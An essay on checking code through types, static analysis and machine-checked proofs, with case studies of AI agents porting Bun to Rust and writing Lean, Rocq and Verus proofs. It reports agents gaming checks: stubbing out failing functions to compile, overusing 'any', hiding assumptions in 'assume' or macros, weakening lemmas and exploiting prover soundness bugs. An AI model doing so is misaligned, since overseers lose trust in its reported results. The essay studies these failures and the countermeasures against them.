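Other static analysers look for faults that the language allows. Suppose diners type their names into a web form and the program pastes each name into a database command. An attacker could type a command instead of a name and perhaps delete the records. An analyser can label everything from the form as untrusted and follow it through each assignment and function call. If untrusted text reaches the database without passing through a function that makes it harmless, the analyser reports it.

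No analyser can get every case right. A program that performs a long calculation and then divides by zero will crash only if the calculation finishes. A tool that could always determine whether such a program crashes could therefore also determine whether any calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. When an analyser can't determine whether code has a fault, it has to either raise an alarm that may be false or report nothing and perhaps miss a fault.

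This often happens when a program chooses which function to call while it is running. The analyser can treat every candidate as a possible call, which causes false alarms, or ignore some, which causes misses. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) measured how common such choices are in the Python projects of two SWE-bench benchmarks. Fewer than 3 percent of the functions relevant to the tasks explicitly made them, so an analyser may miss little in typical code. This is less reassuring for security, because an attacker needs only one route that the analyser missed.

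Type checkers raise some false alarms so that they don't miss the faults they cover. Even if a program has already checked that the number of diners isn't zero, Rust rejects the call until someone converts the number to the right type. Developers tolerate this because the fix is usually quick, whereas a false alarm about an attack can take much longer to investigate.

### Translating old code

Rust's checks don't help with the large amount of existing C code. Rewriting that code by hand is slow, but agents have greatly reduced the work. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a C library for reading images. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new version is as fast as the old one, but the translation still needed human oversight. Differential fuzzing runs both versions on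 the same generated inputs and compares what they do. It can't find faults that the two versions share. If a bill-splitting function loses a cent, for example, its translation passes only if it loses the same cent.

Researchers usually split the work into small steps. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) starts with a mechanical translation, then has agents rewrite one function at a time, compiling and running the program to check that its behaviour stays the same. *ENCRUST* (2026) translates each function separately because models tend to leave out large sections of long files.

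The largest published example is a translation from Zig, in which programmers also manage memory themselves. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days for about $165,000. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun. After the first draft, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them as a list of tasks. For a time they made the code compile by replacing functions that had errors with empty ones, until Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject such workarounds.

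The translation passed all of Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks, yet it introduced 19 known faults. In one, a step that updates a list of files was inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch their own mistakes. Zig always ran that step, but Rust removes this kind of assertion from the version that users get, so the step no longer ran there. The code was valid Rust and worked in the developers' version.

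The compiler also accepted some memory errors. In one case, the Rust code released memory that a C library was still using, which Rust's compiler couldn't detect. An AI reviewer caught the error before the merge.

By July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in `unsafe` blocks. At McIntosh and colleagues' limit of 200 lines an hour, a person would need 135 hours to read those lines and 3,900 to read the whole program. They would also have to check how other code uses each block. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated in May, found that some functions labelled safe were not, and estimated that about 9,300 of the 13,365 `unsafe` blocks could become safe code.

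Users got the new version in August, with *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026). The database company Prisma had already put the port into production and found that it behaved better than the old version. Prisma still wanted people to audit the `unsafe` code and review the translation.

### Whether agents do better in strict languages

An agent can use a checker's error messages to correct its code before anyone else sees it. The system in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) runs a quick check after every edit to Python code and shows the agent any undefined names or syntax errors. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found Rust especially common in new projects and describes it as well suited to agents because its compiler gives detailed feedback.

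Checking types as a model writes can also stop it from making type errors at all. Models produce code in small pieces of text, and *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) blocks any piece that would make it impossible to finish the program without a type error. The check has to account for what the model could write next. If the program needs a number and the model has just written the name of a text variable, the code may still be valid, because the model could go on to add `.length`, which gives the text's length. The method improved the code that models wrote, translated and repaired in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types.

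GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) argues that types help AI fit new code into existing projects. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) repeats GitHub's claim that most compilation failures in model-written code are type errors. That shows which errors compilers catch, but not whether finished programs have fewer faults.

Direct comparisons give mixed results:

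- *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) counted how many of one company's code updates were repairs. With Claude Opus, 42 percent of TypeScript updates and 48 percent of Python updates were, a difference that could easily be chance. With GLM, the model the company ran on its own computers, the figures were 63 and 87 percent. Type checking may therefore help weaker models more, but the two languages probably did different jobs in the product.
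- *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) gave five models the same 100 problems in Java, OCaml, Python and Rust. Agents were most efficient in Python, the only one of the four without compulsory type checks. Languages with less training data cost significantly more for similar success rates.
- In *LoLBench* (2026), which sets long tasks in large projects, agents passed 46 percent of the tests for the new work in Rust and 32 percent in Python, but only 14 percent in Go and 6 percent in Java, which both check types. Each language had different tasks, so these figures say little about the languages themselves.

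A team therefore has little reason to expect agents to solve more problems in a strict language. A better reason to use one is that it rules out certain faults in the finished program, whoever wrote the code.

### When agents switch the checks off

Most languages have escape hatches, which tell the checker to skip certain checks. In TypeScript, a programmer can give a value the type `any`, and the checker then accepts whatever the program does with it. An agent that has to make its code compile may find it easier to use an escape hatch than to fix an error.

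*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) used data from 2025 to compare 545 changes by agents with 269 by people, all involving TypeScript's types. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per change, compared with 0.24 for people. They also used more of TypeScript's other type features, both good and bad, so some of the gap may come from agents making larger changes. The agents also differed from one another, and GitHub's Copilot removed more uses of `any` than it added.

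Teams can ban many escape hatches automatically. A common TypeScript rule rejects code that uses the `any` type, and a Rust project can forbid `unsafe`. *LACUNA* (2026) lets models write code for a program that is already running. It checks the new code's types before running it and uses a restricted compiler mode to close the remaining loopholes. A ban works only if agents can't edit the settings that enforce it.

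Android can't ban `unsafe` because an operating system needs it, but a team in that position can send every change that contains `unsafe` to a human reviewer. This sorts changes more reliably than a risk score, since software can find the word every time.

Other shortcuts are harder to ban. In Rust, adding `.unwrap()` to the conversion from an ordinary number to a non-zero one makes the code compile, but if the number is zero, the program then crashes in the code that calls the function instead of in the function itself. *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, from corrode, recommends automatic warnings for `.unwrap()` and similar calls. But an agent could avoid the warning by treating zero diners as one diner, and no general rule would flag that.

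### What is left for a reviewer

| A reviewer's question | What these tools can establish |
|---|---|
| Can this division crash because n is zero? | A type can rule it out |
| Can the program use memory it has released? | Safe Rust rules it out, if the `unsafe` code beneath it is correct |
| Can text from a web form reach the database unchecked? | An analyser finds many routes, with some misses or false alarms |
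| Do the shares add up to the bill? | Ordinary types can't tell |
| May this person see this record? | Nothing, until someone states the rule |
| Should the team make this change at all? | Nothing |

A Rust version of coreutils, the basic commands of Linux, shows what kinds of errors Rust's checks can miss. Canonical made it the default in its Linux system, Ubuntu, in October 2025, then had outside auditors examine it before the long-term release of April 2026. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that the auditors found 113 issues. Canonical disclosed 44 vulnerabilities. According to corrode, Rust's compiler and the usual checking tools had caught none of them. None of the 44 was a memory error, whereas the original C version had several memory errors in recent years.

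One of the faults was in a safeguard meant to stop people from changing the permissions of every file on a computer. It checked for the folder name `/` but missed `/../`, which is the same folder. In another case, the command `kill -1` tried to stop every process the user could see, while the original requires the user to specify a process. A type checker can't catch either fault, because both are valid instructions that do the wrong thing. Even for Rust, Trail of Bits' *Rust-proof your code with our new Testing Handbook chapter* (2026) includes a checklist for human reviewers, with items such as expressions that Rust evaluates in a different order from C.

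Access to records is a similar problem. Kobzol points out that a programmer can forget to restrict a page to administrators in any language. Types can help enforce the restriction. The page can require a value of a type that only the login code creates, and only for administrators, so that the page won't compile without the check. But someone still has to decide who should be an administrator and which pages to restrict.

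## Machine-checked proof that code meets its specification

Formal verification can check rules that ordinary types can't express, such as the rule that the shares must add up to the bill. A person or an AI writes the rules, which make up the program's formal specification, in a language with an exact logical meaning. Software then checks a mathematical proof that the program obeys them on every input they cover. Until recently, these proofs took so much expert labour that hardly anyone outside research wrote them. With language models, they take far less labour, and some researchers expect proof to replace human reading of code.

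### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A function's specification usually has two parts. A precondition is what must be true when the program calls the function. For a function that splits a restaurant bill, this could be that there is at least one diner. A postcondition is what must be true when the function finishes, such as the shares adding up to the total. The code that calls the function must make sure the precondition holds, and the function only has to work if it does.

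A program may repeat a loop any number of times, so a proof can't follow each pass separately. Instead, it uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after every pass. For example, if someone drops coins into a jar and keeps a tally, the invariant is that the tally equals the number of coins in the jar. If the two are equal at the start and every step keeps them equal, they are equal at the end, however many coins there were.

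### Splitting the bill in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in, and Verus adds them to Rust. In both, the programmer writes the conditions and invariants next to the code. The tool turns the code and its annotations into logical formulas that must all be true if the program meets its specification, and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver searches for values that would make each formula false. If it rules out all such values, it has proved the formula. Otherwise the tool reports an error.

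Here is the faulty function in Dafny. The word `requires` marks a precondition, and `ensures` marks a postcondition. `|shares|` is the number of shares in the list, and `Sum` is a short function that adds up a list.

```dafny
method SplitBill(total: nat, n: nat) returns (shares: seq<int>)
  requires n > 0
  ensures |shares| == n
  ensures Sum(shares) == total
{
  var share := total / n;
  shares := [];
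  while |shares| < n
    invariant |shares| <= n
    invariant Sum(shares) == |shares| * share
  {
    shares := shares + [share];
  }
}
```

The loop adds one share at a time. To show that the shares add up to the total, the solver has to prove three things:

1. The invariant holds before the first pass. The list is empty, so its sum is 0, which equals 0 × share.
2. Each pass preserves it. If k shares add up to k × share, one more share makes k + 1 shares that add up to (k + 1) × share.
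3. The invariant gives the postcondition after the last pass. There are now n shares, so they add up to n × share, which has to equal the total.

The first two are true. The third is false, because for 1,000 cents and three people it would require 3 × 333 to equal 1,000. Dafny therefore reports that it can't prove the postcondition, without anyone having to think of a bill that doesn't divide evenly. If the programmer left out the precondition, Dafny would also reject the division, because n might be zero.

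A corrected version hands out the leftover cents one at a time. Only the body of the function changes:

```dafny
  var share := total / n;
  var extra := total % n;
  shares := [];
  while |shares| < n
    invariant |shares| <= n
    invariant Sum(shares) == |shares| * share + Min(|shares|, extra)
  {
    shares := shares + [if |shares| < extra then share + 1 else share];
  }
```

The percent sign gives the remainder, which is 1 for 1,000 cents and three people, and `Min` picks the smaller of two numbers. The new invariant accounts for the extra cents assigned so far. Each pass preserves it because the next person pays an extra cent only if any are left. The remainder is always smaller than n, so all the extra cents have been assigned by the last pass and the shares add up to n × share + extra. This equals the total by the definition of division with a remainder. In the example, 3 × 333 +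 1 = 1,000. The proof covers every bill and every group size, which no number of tests can do, but requiring a fair split would take another postcondition.

Solvers sometimes fail to prove true formulas, especially those that multiply two unknown numbers, as in n × share. The programmer then has to add intermediate steps as hints. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that users often have to supply such annotations, including loop invariants, and that most developers have never learned the logic needed to write them.

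### Proof assistants

Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle leave more of the proof to the user. The user first states a theorem, for example that the shares add up to the total for every total and every n above zero. The user then builds the proof from commands called tactics, each of which either finishes the current goal or breaks it into simpler ones.

Suppose the goal is to prove that if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true. One tactic splits the assumption into two facts, P and Q. Another splits the goal into two smaller goals, Q and then P. Two more prove these goals by citing the matching facts. If the user cites P when the goal is Q, the proof assistant rejects the step and shows what remains to be proved.

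A small program inside the proof assistant, the kernel, checks every step of the finished proof against fixed logical rules. If a tactic has a bug and produces a wrong step, the kernel rejects it. Dafny's users have to trust a much larger solver and the translation into formulas, but they write far less of the proof.

### Half a day for every line

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct in Rocq, as one of the field's landmark results. According to Dafny, CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

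Proving the core of the seL4 operating system correct took even more work. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that, as of 2009, the proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. At McIntosh and colleagues' limit of 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the code in about 44 hours, so the proof took roughly 800 times as long as a careful reading.

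At that rate, the median Google change of 24 lines would take twelve person-days to prove. If a day of an expert's time costs $800, the proof costs $9,600. In the earlier example, a serious fault in an ordinary change cost $5,000, so the proof would cost more than the fault even if the change were certain to contain one. Kleppmann makes the same argument in general terms and adds that software companies have even less reason to pay, since their users bear much of the cost of bugs. He also guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

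### Kleppmann's prediction

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Language models were becoming good at writing proofs, and he expected them to do it without expert guidance within a few years. They were also producing more code that needed checking. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he thought programmers might eventually stop looking at the code.

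His main reason is that it doesn't matter if a model invents a bad proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The team loses only some computing time, whereas a fault that an AI reviewer wrongly approves reaches users.

A model can therefore be useful for writing proofs even if it is too unreliable to review code. If each independent attempt to prove a true statement has a 10 percent chance of success, 30 attempts have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one valid proof, which the checker will identify. If the code violates its specification, all 30 attempts will fail.

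The argument depends on the specification expressing what people want, and Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to defining that specification. It also depends on models' ability to find the proofs, which researchers were already measuring.

### Writing code and proof together

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. They use "vericoding" to mean having a model write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. The model gets the specification with gaps for the code and proof. If the checker rejects its answer, the model gets the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total. The researchers left out specifications that failed their quality checks and reported a large set of easier Lean tasks separately, so the main results cover about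 6,900 tasks.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

A team willing to pay for nine models could get the results in the last column, because the checker would show which of the nine answers was right. On most benchmarks, a column like this would exaggerate what a team could achieve, since the team wouldn't know which answer to use.

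Dafny's solver completes much of each proof automatically, which probably explains its lead. Verus uses a solver too, but Rust's integers have a maximum size, so the proof also has to show that no calculation exceeds it. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' Lean training data was mainly mathematics, with few proofs about programs. Their set-up also showed the model the state of its proof only five times per task, whereas a person working in Lean sees it constantly.

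These were small problems, most with solutions under 100 lines, and longer solutions failed more often. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language. About a quarter of the valid proofs therefore didn't prove what the original task intended.

Models were already improving quickly. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, which tests whether a model can add the annotations to existing code, the best result rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. All of these models are now more than a year old.

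### Thousands of proofs without an expert

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes early use of Claude Code, which could complete many complex proof steps on its own but needed an expert to manage the project. By July 2026, an agent could do some of this work without a person directing it. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) took the lemmas (small theorems that later proofs build on) of an existing Rocq project, deleted their proofs but kept their statements, and had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, write a new proof for each. If Rocq rejected a proof, the agent received the line that failed, the error message and the remaining goal, and could retry up to 30 times.

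The project was Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. A single proof in Iris can take an expert hours or days. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules, 79 percent of them on the first attempt. The run took 380 hours of model time, an average of just over five minutes per lemma, and the hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. If an expert averaged only one hour per lemma, the same work would take more than two person-years.

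The agent also proved all 318 lemmas in a library where earlier AI systems had proved barely one in eight. Another 217 lemmas concerned Rust's standard library, including types that let several parts of a program share data. These lemmas help prove that the library's `unsafe` code is correct in a simplified model of Rust.

But people had already done much of the hard thinking by choosing the definitions, dividing each large result into small lemmas and proving every lemma. A team verifying a new program has to do all this first, and may spend days trying to prove something false. The original proofs are also public, so the model may have trained on them. However, the agent had no internet access during the test, and Kan and colleagues report that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases.

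They also tried 72 lemmas that volunteers had not yet transferred from Rocq to Lean, so the agent had no Lean proofs to copy. It proved all of them in under two hours, though it may have already encountered the Rocq versions. It proved 90 percent of these lemmas on the first attempt, compared with 76 percent of their larger Rocq counterparts. Dividing a proof into small pieces helps, and someone has to decide where to divide it.

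The experiment also qualifies Kleppmann's argument about the checker. An agent that can edit files can make a file pass without getting an invalid proof past the kernel. It can mark a proof as skipped, add an assumption that grants the conclusion, or delete or weaken the lemma. Kan and colleagues blocked the first two tricks automatically and confirmed after each turn that every target lemma was still present and unchanged. Bursuc and colleagues needed similar safeguards against models that added false assumptions, from which any statement follows. A team that relies on proofs has to keep the agent from changing the specification, just as it has to protect its tests.

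Changing verified code can break existing proofs. If agents can write proofs this quickly, they may also be able to repair broken ones. If a change broke ten lemmas and each repair took the average of 321 seconds, an agent would finish in about 54 minutes without human help. The definitions and statements in Kan and colleagues' experiment never changed, so it didn't test such repairs.

### Proving that existing libraries don't crash

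The largest project so far dealt with software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem.

All of these libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to a library. The team turned the expectation behind each test into a theorem stating that, for every input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The theorems covered 239 fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude wrote the proofs, Rocq's kernel checked them, and the work took a few weeks.

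A proof adds the most where someone may attack the software. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that works, so clean runs on random inputs offer little protection. The proof covers every input under 64 MB, while a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The proofs were about the compiled instructions rather than the source code, so a faulty compiler couldn't undermine them, but this made them enormous. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, and about 180 million lines in total. Reading that much at 200 lines an hour would take some 500 person-years, but nobody needs to read it because Rocq's kernel checks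 the proofs.

Trying to prove that a program can't crash also exposes bugs that could make it crash. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make it write past the end of a memory buffer.

These proofs establish much less about each program than seL4's does. A proof that the bill-splitting function never crashes would rule out the failure with zero diners but not the lost cent, unless the fuzz test asserted that the shares add up to the total. But the team could obtain specifications for 123 libraries without first working out what each one should do, because no library should crash. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the specifications of some programs that it couldn't verify.

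Two smaller results in the same project concerned whether code behaves correctly, not just whether it crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression method, follows the format's published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. To check that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard Python interpreter. The results matched for 99.95 percent of the programs, and the 850 or so mismatches involved known edge cases.

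Specialists were involved throughout. Anthropic lists fifteen authors, including Nickolai Zeldovich, who had worked on verified file systems years earlier. The work took a few weeks with experts using Claude, and a team without such people might need much longer or fail.

### From RISC-V to ordinary computers

The libraries ran on a mathematical model of RISC-V, a relatively simple kind of processor, with one task at a time and a fixed amount of memory. Most people run them on x86 or ARM processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to do the same for x86, by far the more complicated of the two designs the team compared.

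Programs often have to compare two pieces of text. In the RISC-V set-up, the standard routine for this has 14 instructions and 4 jumps to other places in the code. The version that ran on the team's x86 machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed. Before its own code starts, a plain C program on x86 also runs about ten times as many different instructions as one on RISC-V.

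Between mid-September and the end of October 2026, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 used AI models under expert guidance to model such programs in Lean and prove a security property of one complete program, from start to exit. The proof assumes a particular processor and other conditions on the system. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind. Verifying one program in six weeks is far from being able to verify any program a company might run, but much of the work went into a model and a library of proofs that later projects can reuse.

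### Use in industry

When Kleppmann made his prediction, he described formal verification as rare in industry, even for medical devices and aircraft. Less than a year later, Keles (2026) concluded in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI had already made it mainstream. He points to a growing number of start-ups and interest from the developers of leading coding agents. He also cites Google DeepMind's verification of parts of the messaging system Signal, and the company Harmonic, which offers verification of C programs and hardware designs.

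Security auditors also report growing use of formal verification. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) attributes the growth to AI tools that can increasingly do the work. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI models, audits or verification, and it shows interest more clearly than everyday use.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example from ordinary product development. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to express the code of one of the company's developer tools in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 bug fixes, some for bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order.

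This run used formal methods to find bugs but did not prove that none remain. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, point out that such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because any proof applies to the Lean version and may not hold for the code users run if the two differ. They still consider the method valuable because a team can reuse a formal model to generate tests and check later versions.

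None of these examples shows a company that has stopped reading ordinary changes because it has proofs of them. Proofs seem most plausible as a replacement for code review in small pieces of code with short, stable specifications, such as a compression routine or the arithmetic in a payment system. A reviewer could read a few lines of conditions instead of the code, and an agent could change the code as often as needed, as long as it supplied a new proof each time.

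## What a proof leaves unchecked

A reviewer who reads a program's formal conditions instead of its code assumes that the conditions rule out every program the team wouldn't want, and that the proof checker and everything it depends on work correctly. Both assumptions have failed in verified software.

### Specifications that allow wrong programs

The Dafny specification of the bill-splitting function requires only n shares that add up to the total, so one of three people could still pay all 1,000 cents. Even if nobody can pay a negative amount, which this specification doesn't forbid, 501,501 different lists of three shares add up to 1,000 cents. One more postcondition excludes almost all of them, because it doesn't let any two shares differ by more than a cent:

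```dafny
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < n && 0 <= j < n
        ==> shares[i] <= shares[j] + 1
```

Three lists still satisfy the specification. In each, one person pays 334 cents and the others pay 333, but the specification doesn't say who pays the extra cent. The corrected function in the previous section always charges it to whoever comes first. If the program sorts diners by customer number, the longest-standing customers will pay slightly more for years. That may be acceptable, but the proof can't show whether it is.

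A specification can also leave out part of what a program does. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a model wrote a specification for a Java function that swaps upper and lower case and returns any other character unchanged. The verifier reported no errors, even though the precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly, and the postcondition was too weak. The verifier also accepts the postcondition "true", which every program meets.

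### Proofs with almost nothing to prove

Empty specifications can be very common if a team judges programs only by whether the verifier accepts them. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming exercises by a method from an earlier paper, in which the model writes each program in Dafny, Dafny checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of 1,640 attempts, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved, for instance, that these programs would finish and wouldn't read past the end of a list, but it had proved nothing general about their answers.

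The model was probably imitating the example in its instructions, which had no postcondition either. Most of the programs were right anyway, and 92.6 percent of attempts passed the usual tests. Only 77.4 percent passed a stricter set, so more than a fifth of the programs that Dafny accepted must have failed at least one test.

Vempaty and colleagues emphasise a lower figure, the 1.9 percent of accepted programs with a postcondition that referred to the separately written specification. This figure overstates the problem because, as they acknowledge, a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to another file.

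They then tested their own system, which rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) on another. Faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests may explain some of these failures.

On the second benchmark, the researchers also examined the specifications of the 1,316 programs that passed. Only 535 (41 percent) had the right precondition and a postcondition that accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones. The other programs may well have been correct, but their proofs were weaker evidence of that than they seemed.

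### People write faulty specifications too

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. For each problem, an agent must read a description, write a formal specification and prove it equivalent to one that a person wrote. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the human-written specification. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 attempted every problem, and could report that a task was impossible because of an error in the benchmark.

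The audit found flaws in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted all these findings. Another 13 problems had ambiguous descriptions.

In 48 of the 80 cases, the person had used Lean incorrectly. In 15, they had written "and" where the rule needed "if". Suppose the shares must add up to the total if there is at least one diner. With "and", the rule requires both that there is at least one diner and that the shares add up. This is false when there are no diners, so no program can meet the rule on every input.

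Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. Claude wrote and proved programs that met 34 of the flawed ones, GPT-5.4 did so for 33, and Kimi for 24. The equivalence test also counts any two specifications that no program can meet as equivalent, which let Claude pass it twice.

The agents' own specifications seemed better. Over several runs, Claude wrote an acceptable one for 159 of the 161 problems. But the problems were small, and Claude itself judged which specifications were acceptable, although the researchers inspected its judgements.

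Models do worse on harder material. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent's formal versions of graduate-level statements compiled in Lean 89.5 percent of the time but were faithful to the originals only 60.5 percent of the time.

### Assumptions that the agent adds

Provers let users state some facts without proof, because the prover can't examine hardware or somebody else's library. In Verus, users do this with `assume`. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a common form of cheating: a model puts the whole postcondition inside an `assume`. Verus then reports no errors, although the model has proved nothing about the result.

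Software can search for such commands, but agents can disguise them. *TLA-Verus* (2026) gives examples of proofs that import a command under a harmless name or hide it in a macro (code that expands into other code). *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter method for its benchmark of 43 Lean projects. It transfers only the agent's own sections into a fresh copy of the project and rejects any proof that depends on an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) outside an approved list.

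Banning every assumption isn't practical in ordinary software. *SWE-Proof* (2026) asks models to fix user-reported problems and prove the fixes correct. Proving the correctness of every function that the new code calls, and every function those call, quickly becomes too much for automatic verifiers, and the source code of some libraries isn't available. The benchmark therefore assumes how those functions behave, after comparing each assumption with the function's actual behavior when run.

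Good instructions can reduce the number of assumptions, or unproved facts, that a proof relies on. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) gave an agent written guidance on doubly linked lists, in which every item points to both its neighbours. These lists are notoriously hard to verify, but the agent produced strong specifications that relied on few assumptions.

An assumption can also be impossible without looking suspicious. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a model had to express in Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, if the bill-splitting function required n to be both above and below zero, Dafny would accept any code.

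### Faults beneath the proof

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof about a program to hold in practice, such as the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Most were in the unproved code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. The study found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

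Xuejun Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2011, when they tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. According to the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the verified optimisation steps of the compiler CompCert had no bugs, but there were bugs in its unverified front end, which reads the source code.

The same post describes a case from April 2026 involving lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. The blogger removed the proofs and had Claude attack the code without telling it that the program was verified. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. But a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes could crash the program, because the part that reads archives, which nobody had verified, tried to reserve that much memory.

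Claude also found a way to write past the end of a memory buffer in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April.

A fault in the proof checker is worse, because it can let a false theorem pass. Lean's developers fixed two such faults in its kernel in July 2026. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is checking it, and a malicious program could use either fault to make the kernel accept any theorem. They say Patrick Hulin discovered the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second was found after Ramana Kumar published a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the second fault to prove that 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms.

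A second checker is the obvious safeguard, but Lean's developers explain that a forged proof could exploit separate bugs in both checkers at once. Nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently, didn't have the second fault, but Kumar's forged proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, had withstood the first fault but not the second.

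Proofs written in good faith are very unlikely to trigger such faults. The risk comes from agents that will try anything to get a proof accepted. Brossard quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, who expects more cases because AI systems are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs". This weakens Kleppmann's argument that a bad proof wastes only computing time. Using several independent checkers still helps a great deal, because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each one.

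A proof about a Lean version of a program may also not hold for the code people use, for example because the model that rewrote the program in Lean left out what happens after an error. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description from the paper that introduced the method, and that description had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on agreement with the real system.

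Anthropic's proofs about compiled instructions avoid this problem, but Keles calls their remaining trusted base "still huge" because it includes mathematical models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

### What specifications leave out

The conditions on the bill-splitting function restrict the shares it returns but not the time it takes, so a version that needed an hour for each bill would pass. Ye and colleagues found that agents sometimes avoided a hard-to-verify algorithm by writing a simpler one that met the same specifications. This is sensible unless the original was complicated because it had to be fast.

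Such conditions also don't usually restrict what else a function does. A function could return the right shares and still write the diners' card numbers to a file that strangers can read. A proof about results offers little protection against an agent that plants malicious code, unless the specification also limits what the program may read, write and send.

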